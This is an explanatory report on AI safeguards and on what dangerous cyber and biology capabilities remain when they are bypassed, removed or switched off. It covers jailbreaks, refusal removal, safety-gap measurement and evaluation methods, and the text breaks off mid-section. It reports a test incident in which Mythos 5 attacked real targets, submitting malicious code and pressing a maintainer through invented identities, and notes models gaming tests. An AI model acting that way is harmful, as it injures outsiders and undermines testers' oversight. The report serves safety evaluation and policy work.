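# AI Models Without Their Safeguards: What Dangerous Capabilities Remain, and How Governments and Developers Respond After Release

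## Safeguards, capabilities and the two ways a model is released

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text and code. A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some of what a model learns can be used to cause harm. For example, a model that can help a programmer find and fix a security flaw can also help an intruder find it. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning anything trained into a model or placed around it that stops it from giving dangerous help.

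Users sometimes bypass a model's safeguards, people remove them from downloaded copies, and developers sometimes turn them off on purpose. The model usually still has the capabilities that the safeguards restricted. How much anyone can do about that depends heavily on whether the developer releases the weights to the public or keeps them on servers it controls.

### What a model can do and what it will do

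A model's capability is what it can do when nothing restricts it, and its willingness is what it actually does when asked. Developers build the two at different stages. Pretraining comes first and gives the model broad knowledge and skills, with no safety rules. Post-training then shapes how the model responds and teaches it to decline some requests. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that current safety training changes surface behaviour "without altering underlying model capabilities".

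A refusal is therefore poor evidence about a model's ability. A model that declines to write attack code might be very good or very bad at it, and the user sees the same refusal either way.

Developers sometimes target the ability itself, mainly by filtering the training data. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for those two models, whose weights it then published. Filtering is of limited use in cybersecurity, because much of what helps an attacker also helps a defender, and removing all of it would ruin the model for security work. A model can also combine individually harmless-looking material into something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers currently rely more on measures they apply after deployment.

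### The layers of protection

The first safeguard is refusal training. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, including examples of declining, and trains it to imitate them. People or other AI systems then compare the model's answers, and the developer uses their preferences as a reward signal. The resulting behavior is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the model includes it. But users find wordings that get forbidden answers, and when the developer trains against one wording, somebody finds another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this a game of cat and mouse. Training harder against misuse can also make the model decline ordinary medical questions.

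The next layer, outside the model, is the classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude Fable 5, which the US developer Anthropic released in June 2026, has a two-step version for cybersecurity, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The first step is a probe, a detector that takes little compute and monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic. When the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. Running the second model on all traffic would be slow and expensive.

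Classifiers mostly check a conversation as it happens. Monitoring examines many conversations afterward, which can reveal an attacker who has split a task across requests or accounts so that no single piece looks harmful. Anthropic made 30-day retention of all traffic a condition of using Fable 5 and any model of similar or greater capability, including for business customers, partly to catch such attacks. The company promises not to train on the data and to log every time a person looks at it, but retention is still a real loss of privacy. When monitoring finds something suspicious, the host can pass the case to a human reviewer, end the session, close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police.

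A developer can also limit who has access to a model. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. TechSpot reported that about 150 organisations had access and had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems since April 2026. This helps defenders, but it also gives some idea of what the same model could do for an attacker.

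Developers stack these layers because they expect each one to fail sometimes. Bengio and colleagues find that developers have made safeguards harder to bypass, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

Users reach a hosted model only through a service that its developer or a partner controls, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Whether outsiders have the weights is the distinction that matters for safeguards, though release options range from models that nobody outside the company can use to releases that include the training data and code. Most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers don't release the training data and code.

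| Layer | Hosted model | Open-weight model, once downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stays in place, though users may find ways round it | Comes with the weights, but the holder can train it away |
| Classifiers | Run on whatever traffic the host chooses | Run only if the person operating the copy installs them |
| Monitoring and bans | The host sees use and can close accounts | The developer cannot see private use and has no account to close |
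| Access limits | The host can vet users and change its mind | End when the developer publishes the weights |
| Correction or withdrawal | One change reaches every user | Old copies keep working |

Well-meaning users can add back some of the protections missing from the right-hand column. OpenAI warns companies building on gpt-oss that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. A bank or a hospital can add those, but a criminal has no reason to. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model. Refusal training remains in the model after release, but UK AISI describes it as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights.

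The two kinds of release differ most in how a developer can correct a model afterwards. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control order, trained a new classifier and restored the model on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists a later change to Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, and users didn't have to install anything for either change.

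OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss. It acknowledges in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past refusals, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a takedown doesn't remove copies on private machines or stop someone from uploading one elsewhere. Publishing a safer version doesn't help much either, because nobody has to switch to it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts its legal analysis from the same loss of control.

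The weights of a hosted model can be stolen, and the developer could not then correct the stolen copy. Stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones, and thieves would probably target the most capable models. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the biological capabilities of the model behind Fable 5 without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not currently believe such states are prioritising the attempt.

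### What open weights are good for

Cost is a large part of the reason developers still publish weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and published weights let universities, small companies and poorer countries build on work they could never afford to do themselves. They can adapt a model to legal drafting, medical notes or a minority language that no large developer serves well.

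Open-weight models also help protect privacy, because an organisation can run them on its own machines and keep sensitive records in-house. OpenAI makes this case for health care, where privacy and cost are both obstacles to using hosted services. Its larger gpt-oss model came close to o3, then one of the company's best hosted models, on a test of realistic health conversations. That model fits on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, about what an ordinary laptop has.

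UK AISI names stability as another benefit of open weights, because a provider cannot change or retire a model that its users already hold. The same property makes a dangerous release permanent, and there is no obvious way to have the benefit without the risk. Open weights also let outsiders look for flaws, and some safety research, including part of UK AISI's own, is impossible without them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. The paper accepts that retraining can remove a model's built-in safeguards with very little computing power. It treats testing before release, staged release and the tracing of AI-made content as partial protections that have to work together. Bengio and colleagues make the narrower argument that the benefits of publishing a model may outweigh the added risk if it is not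 capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. On that view, most open-weight releases are not the problem, and the hard cases are the few most capable models.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic describes them as "two configurations" with the same underlying weights. Refusal training changes the weights, so both must have the same refusal training and differ only in their classifiers and in who may log in.

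Anthropic can also lift safeguards for some subjects and keep them for others. Its planned programme for biologists would give them the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on.

Fable 5's extra classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), and work on building frontier AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and the app notifies the user. For programmers who connect their own software to the model, flagged requests are blocked unless they arrange otherwise. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no hand-over to another model, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5.

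Comparing the two configurations shows roughly how much the safeguards are holding back. ExploitBench, a test of attack-writing skill, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and counts how many of 16 markers of progress towards a working attack the model reaches. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 markers with safeguards off and with the test software prompting it to continue whenever it stopped early. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56, according to the table in Anthropic's system card. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

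That is a strong result, but it has two limitations. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had usually done some work before it was stopped. App users can also still use Opus 4.8 after the flag. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete such high-risk requests. But Opus 4.8 scored half as high as Mythos 5, which looks more like the result of a weaker attacker than an incapable one. Anthropic also turned off Opus 4.8's safeguards for that measurement, though, and the public gets the model with them on.

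### Bypassed, removed or switched off

People often talk about a model "without its safeguards" as if that were one condition. It covers at least three.

In a bypass, or jailbreak, a user gets an answer that the safeguards should have blocked, without changing the model. How much the user gains varies widely, and Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of bypass. Minor ones get answers only to requests that the classifiers were blocking out of caution, narrow harmful ones unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The developer of a hosted model can watch for bypasses, patch them and close the accounts of people who use them.

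Removal is different because it alters a copy of the weights. The result is a safety-stripped model that its maker can pass on to others, who can use it without cleverly worded prompts. Removal normally requires holding the weights, but some hosted services let customers retrain a model inside the service, which could weaken its refusals. In that case, the developer can screen the training material and still cut the customer off.

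Developers and authorised testers also switch safeguards off deliberately. In Mythos 5, for example, the classifiers are lifted but the weights are unchanged. Anthropic did much of its chemical and biological testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the harmlessness safeguards. Even that version showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of the tasks, and Anthropic did not directly compare its performance with the finished model's. A test result with "safeguards off" therefore means little unless the tester specifies which safeguards were removed.

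Confusing these cases leads to bad inferences. Mythos 5's ExploitBench score is a fair guide to the capabilities a vetted partner has, or that a thief with the weights might get. It is almost useless for judging what a Fable 5 user gains from a minor bypass, which may be nothing beyond what other tools already provide. A new classifier on Fable 5 also does nothing about a copy of another company's model that has had its safeguards removed.

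Testers can measure how much dangerous capability remains in each case using the safety gap, which is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. A large gap does not necessarily mean a large danger, so it has to be read alongside uplift, which is what the model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. What a developer or government can still do after release depends on who holds the weights.

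## How testers measure what a model can do without its safeguards

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss before the company published it. The version meant for release scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. To measure what such a model can do in biology, testers have to remove or bypass the safeguards. Their method depends on whether they have the weights or the developer's help. They also test the safeguards separately to learn what the safeguards would have blocked.

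### Comparing a model before and after removal

Anyone who holds the weights can test a model as released, remove its safeguards and run the same test again. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this, built at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. It defines the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between the two versions, meaning how well each can give accurate, usable instructions in response to a harmful request. To do so, a model must both have the relevant knowledge and comply with the request.

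The direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and compare the replies with experts' answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk in itself. They measure knowledge and willingness separately instead. For knowledge they use nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The software records which of the four options the model rates most probable, so a refusal can't hide what the model knows. For willingness they put 1,111 openly harmful questions to the model, and another AI system judges whether each reply complied. They then multiply the two results:

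effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly and refuses 90% of harmful requests. It complies with the other 10%, so its effective success rate is 0.60 × 0.10, or 6%. After someone removes its safeguards, accuracy falls to 57% and refusals fall to 5%, so the effective rate rises to 0.57 × 0.95, or about 54%. The safety gap is the difference between the two rates, 48 percentage points. The small loss of knowledge has little effect on the result compared with the fall in refusals.

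The product is only a rough guide because it assumes that a model does as well on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will be too high if the model does worse on the dangerous ones. Guessing can also inflate the estimate. A model that knows nothing gets 25% of four-option questions right, so once it stopped refusing, it would appear to have a sizeable safety gap even though it had no dangerous knowledge. Removing the safeguards can also damage a model in ways that multiple-choice questions don't reveal, so the toolkit compares the quality of the model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions before and after removal.

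### Hosted models with the outer safeguards off

Outside testers can't remove a hosted model's safeguards themselves, but its developer can give them a version without the system-level safeguards, the classifiers and other protections around the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, uses such versions to measure capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with three American hosted models tested this way: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

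CAISI tested every model, hosted or open-weight, with its refusal training intact. The comparison is fair in one respect, since a downloaded model also comes with refusal training and without classifiers. But the results will understate what a model can do if it refuses some of the tasks. That is probably a smaller problem in cybersecurity than in biology, because many cyber tasks look like ordinary security work. In OpenAI's tests, its o3 model refused only 0.7% of the cyber tasks with its normal safeguards on.

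CAISI downloaded the open-weight models and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using the developers' services, where results might differ. A faulty installation can make a model look weaker than it is, so CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2 on a science test and a mathematics test.

### The worst case for an open-weight model

Testing a model only as released does not show what it could do after someone modifies it. OpenAI would be unable to recall gpt-oss after release, so it tried to build the most dangerous version of the larger gpt-oss model that a serious adversary might produce. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. The researchers removed the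 model's refusals and then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's most effective methods.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 overall and at most slightly above the open-weight models in biology, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The Chinese models did not get the same extra training, so the study underestimated how dangerous they could become. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which supports the conclusion that its release added little to the existing danger.

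Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing a new model only with existing ones. If each open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass the test while capabilities gradually rise to a dangerous level. They want developers to consider absolute capability as well.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes worst-case testing a general rule. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.ai, the company that makes GLM-5.2. A developer can assess a hosted model as customers will use it, with refusal training and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue, the developer should assess the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract through further training.

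Most people who download a model could not do that work themselves, but they can use a copy that a professional team has published with the safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability level acceptable in a hosted model may be too high for one with public weights.

This rule gives an upper limit, not a forecast. A group that can spend millions on retraining may have other ways to do the same thing, so testers also have to consider uplift, or how much the model adds to what the group could do without it. The upper limit is itself uncertain, because a worst-case test shows only what one team managed to get out of the model. Wallace and colleagues say they might have missed some of the model's capabilities because their training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and because they gave the model only simple tools.

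Few developers appear to have tested their models with the safeguards removed. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done so. CAISI reported that Z.ai had published no results on cyber capability or safeguards for GLM-5.2, though the report came out four months before Z.ai's framework.

### Testing the safeguards on their own

Testing a model's capabilities with its safeguards off can't show what those safeguards would have stopped. CAISI measures that separately by testing the public versions, with classifiers left on for hosted models and open-weight models run as downloaded.

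One test uses 30 plainly malicious cyber requests. CAISI gives each model the requests unaltered, and again with whichever of 30 public bypasses works best on that model. AI graders judge whether the model complied, and CAISI also measures how much relevant detail the reply contained, because a bypass can produce a useless answer. With GLM-5.2, the best public bypass tended to make replies less detailed.

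CAISI also gives the models ten attack-writing tasks and counts how many messages they complete before a refusal or a block, up to a maximum of 300. The two tests can give very different results for the same model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests but none of the attack-writing tasks, so its safeguards would have looked fairly good on the request list alone. CAISI treats even the combined results as a lower bound on how easily an open-weight model can be misused, because they cover only misuse through prompting.

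### Skill tasks, cyber ranges and the exploit ladder

The simplest cyber tests are sets of separate skill tasks. Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. CAISI has a collection of 285 difficult ones.

UK AISI grades its tasks by the human experience they typically require. Its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and hosted models used 70 tasks:

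| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task. The grading makes the scores easy to interpret, but there are so few expert tasks that the result on one can change the expert score by 12.5 points.

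A model might have all these skills and still be unable to carry out an attack from start to finish. To test that, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses that experts have chained together. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers and servers in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it can break in.

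Testers usually report the average number of steps a model completes over ten runs. That average should be read together with the number of complete attacks. In the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a Chinese model reached step 17 on average but finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Testers also can't easily tell why a model stalls. UK AISI notes that it may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be losing track of a long plan.

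ExploitBench, which Anthropic used to compare Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, examines one kind of target, Chrome's V8 engine, in much more depth. In each of the 41 tasks, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model can exploit a flaw, not whether it could have found it. The automatic grader, which the benchmark's creators, Lee and Brumley, describe in *ExploitBench* (2026), runs each attack several times with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a solution that works only by luck should fail.

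*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study of how AI agents handle long attack tasks, sets out the benchmark's 16 markers of progress in five tiers:

| Tier | Markers | What the model has managed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (lowest) | 2 | Reach the flawed code |
| 4 | 3 | Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash |
| 3 | 4 | Gain some access to memory inside the engine's protective sandbox |
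| 2 | 5 | Gain access to memory beyond the sandbox |
| 1 (highest) | 2 | Take control of the program and run code of its own |

CAISI reports the percentage of available markers that a model captured. A model that cleared only the three lowest tiers on every task would have 9 of 16 markers, or 56%, without ever escaping the sandbox. For this reason, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* separately reports how often a model reached the top two tiers, where several publicly available models struggle.

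### CAISI's combined scale

To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI combines the results into one scale. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it separates how good the students are from how hard the questions were. CAISI takes the record of which models solved which tasks and estimates an ability *A* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each task. In the points CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task is

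*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *A*)/400))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Every extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, and an extra 200 points multiplies them by about 3.2. Chess ratings use the same arithmetic.

Odds are not the same as chances. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. Ten times that is 10 to 1, which is a chance of about 91%. The same gain in points is worth more or less depending on where the model started:

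| Chance at the start | With 200 points more | With 400 points more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The scale reduces cyber ability to a single number, so two models with the same number may have different strengths. The precision of that number depends on how much testing a model has had. UK AISI and CAISI had only ExploitBench results to place Kimi K3 on the scale, and its margin of error was wider than those of the other models. The points measure success on test tasks and don't translate into real-world damage at a fixed rate.

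### Why scores come out too low or too high

Testers rarely bring out everything a model can do. UK AISI says its July comparison probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. An attacker might spend weeks developing better tools and instructions for one particular model.

Limits on computing also affect scores. Testers cap the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model may read and write. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million per attempt on its skill tasks and 100 million per run on "The Last Ones". At list prices, the larger allowance cost only about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and a criminal group could easily pay for more. Comparisons between models seem to change less than the scores themselves when the limit is raised. When UK AISI raised the skill-task limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set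 of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same hosted models.

Attackers can also make more attempts at a task than testers do. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but so many failures on a live network would probably expose the attacker.

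The ranges have the opposite fault, because they are easier to attack than a well-protected network. "The Last Ones" has no defenders responding to the attack, no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and a route to the end that its designers built in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that a model that completes it can attack a small, weakly defended network once inside. UK AISI has since built harder ranges with stronger security measures, which it describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

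Public tests can also overstate a model's ability because the questions or their answers may be in its training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

Small differences between scores mean little, because the same model's score can differ by three percentage points between evaluations. Anthropic's ExploitBench result for Opus 4.8 works out to 35% of the markers, while CAISI got 38% with its own version of the test software. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's early July report and 24% in the joint assessment later that month.

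If a model notices it is being tested, the result could be too low because the model holds back, or too high because it does things it would not do to a real target. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers have no reliable way to correct for this.

### When a test reaches real people

Tests with safeguards off can also cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

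Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and UK AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the model from succeeding.

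The missing classifiers only partly explain this behavior. They are mainly meant to stop people from misusing a model, and nobody had asked Mythos 5 to attack outsiders. UK AISI points to the difficulty of the task, the open internet connection and the lack of any instruction to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, but the model sometimes behaved the same way when the instructions were correct.

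Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for UK AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less marked problems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

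Other testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models ran without cyber safeguards, which Anthropic calls standard for such tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

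UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It originally allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Restricting that access makes the tests safer, but a model that can't download tools may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it.

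## What happens to a model's abilities when its safeguards are removed

Removing a model's refusal training usually has little effect on its knowledge. Researchers have shown this fairly well with multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects. Far fewer public tests cover long tasks, where a model has to use tools and follow a plan over many steps, and their results conflict.

### Why ability can survive

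Refusal training comes after pretraining and mainly changes whether the model answers. It does little to erase earlier learning, since a model has to interpret a request for attack code, at least roughly, to recognise it as one. Most of that learning is still in the weights when someone undoes the refusal training.

Refusal also seems to be fairly separate from the rest of a model's behaviour. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) builds on earlier work that traced refusals partly to a recognisable pattern in a model's internal activity. If refusals depend heavily on one such pattern, a person can weaken them without disturbing much else.

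Changing the weights that contribute to refusals can make a model worse, because those weights also contribute to other things. People who publish safety-stripped models may also compress them to run on cheaper hardware, or alter them in ways they don't document. Further training in a dangerous subject can increase a model's ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such training among the risks of open weights. All of this assumes that the developer did not remove the dangerous knowledge during training.

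### Knowledge before and after

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI measured the safety gap in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for two families of open-weight models. They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which have 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

These are the cyber results for Llama, before and after the researchers retrained the models to comply. The safety gap in the last column combines knowledge and compliance.

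| Parameters | Cyber knowledge | Compliance with harmful cyber requests | Quality of harmless answers | Safety gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36% → 35% | 3% → 60% | 80% → 58% | 20 |
| 3 billion | 40% → 39% | 3% → 50% | 89% → 74% | 18 |
| 8 billion | 46% → 44% | 1% → 80% | 93% → 70% | 35 |
| 70 billion | 57% → 56% | 12% → 82% | 97% → 84% | 39 |
| 405 billion | 62% → 62% | 5% → 87% | 97% → 92% | 51 |

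No model's cyber knowledge score fell by more than two points when its safeguards were removed. Results in the other subjects were similar. The largest Llama model scored 85% in biology both before and after, and its chemistry score went from 73% to 74%.

The gap between models with and without their safeguards grows with size, mainly because bigger models know more. Correcting for lucky guesses makes the growth steeper, with the cyber gap rising from about 8 points in the smallest Llama to about 40 in the largest. The released versions' scores barely rose with size.

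The gap doesn't grow smoothly with model size, and a small gap can mean that the model had weak safeguards when it was released. In biology, the 70-billion-parameter Llama has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one (49 points against 53), but only because it already complied with 18% of harmful biology requests as released. The Qwen models show this more clearly. The smallest complied with 73% of harmful cyber requests as released, so it had few safeguards to remove, and its gap was slightly negative. The largest went from 21% compliance to 94%, and its gap was 45 points. The gap therefore widens across the Qwen family partly because the larger models had stronger safeguards to remove.

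Refusals can also weaken by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues retrained the same models only on safe answers, much as a company might when adapting a model to its business. The largest Llama's compliance with harmful cyber requests still rose from 5% to between 38% and 71%, depending on the training run. A company could publish such a model without realising that its refusals had weakened.

Removing the safeguards did some damage to the models' answers to harmless trivia questions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's answer quality fell 23 points, but its cyber knowledge score fell only two, so the multiple-choice test barely detected the damage. The loss in quality was much smaller in the largest model. A different removal method left quality almost unchanged in most models, but it failed on the smallest Qwen, and the researchers couldn't produce a good version of the largest Llama with it.

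These results are strong evidence that refusal training in those models suppressed answers without removing the knowledge. But both model families are now old, dating from 2024, and had fairly basic safeguards. Multiple-choice questions also can't test whether a model could carry out an attack.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous

Wallace and colleagues went further in August 2025 and tried to give the larger gpt-oss model dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity through extra training. They also tested a version with only the refusals removed, to separate the effect of removal from that of the extra training. This version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on a general science test.

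The extra training in biology improved the model's performance considerably, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it gained new skill, including better use of web searches. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory know-how and scored lower on the other three. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training material to address that weakness.

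SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well on them as o3, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, however, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released.

Extra training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance, raising its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the cyber tests. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Other methods of improving the model's performance, such as having it choose the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points.

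This is partly because the original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so removing its refusals unlocked no extra ability. Web access didn't help much either. The model did not search in 74% of cases, and searching helped it make progress in only 4%. It failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in the general skills involved, so a little more practice on security puzzles made little difference.

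OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level in either subject. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Outsiders can check only part of that reasoning. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. OpenAI acted on most of the urgent ones, but it never published clear criteria for what counts as "High". It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the "High" threshold.

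METR's review was also limited. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval for the text, and did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

### What has changed since gpt-oss

Open-weight models have become much more capable since August 2025. CAISI found that the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published in June 2026, were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model only four months older. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it would use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls.

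By December, some open-weight models had overtaken leading hosted ones on some coding tests. Amazon (2026) published comparisons when it launched its open-weight model, Ergo. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 71.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2%. On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra scored far higher than both open-weight models, with 67.9% to Kimi's 35.7% and Ergo's 21.3%. These scores measure coding and scientific work, not attacks. But Wallace and colleagues attributed gpt-oss's poor cyber results largely to weak general skill at long tasks, and newer models have improved a lot at those.

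So the gpt-oss result is a poor guide to current models. A model that keeps losing track of its work gains little from training in security, while a more competent one might gain much more. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach "High" if progress continued at the same pace.

### Before-and-after tests on longer tasks

There are still few public tests of AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task) before and after their safeguards are removed. Two from 2026 compare original models with copies whose safeguards third parties had removed.

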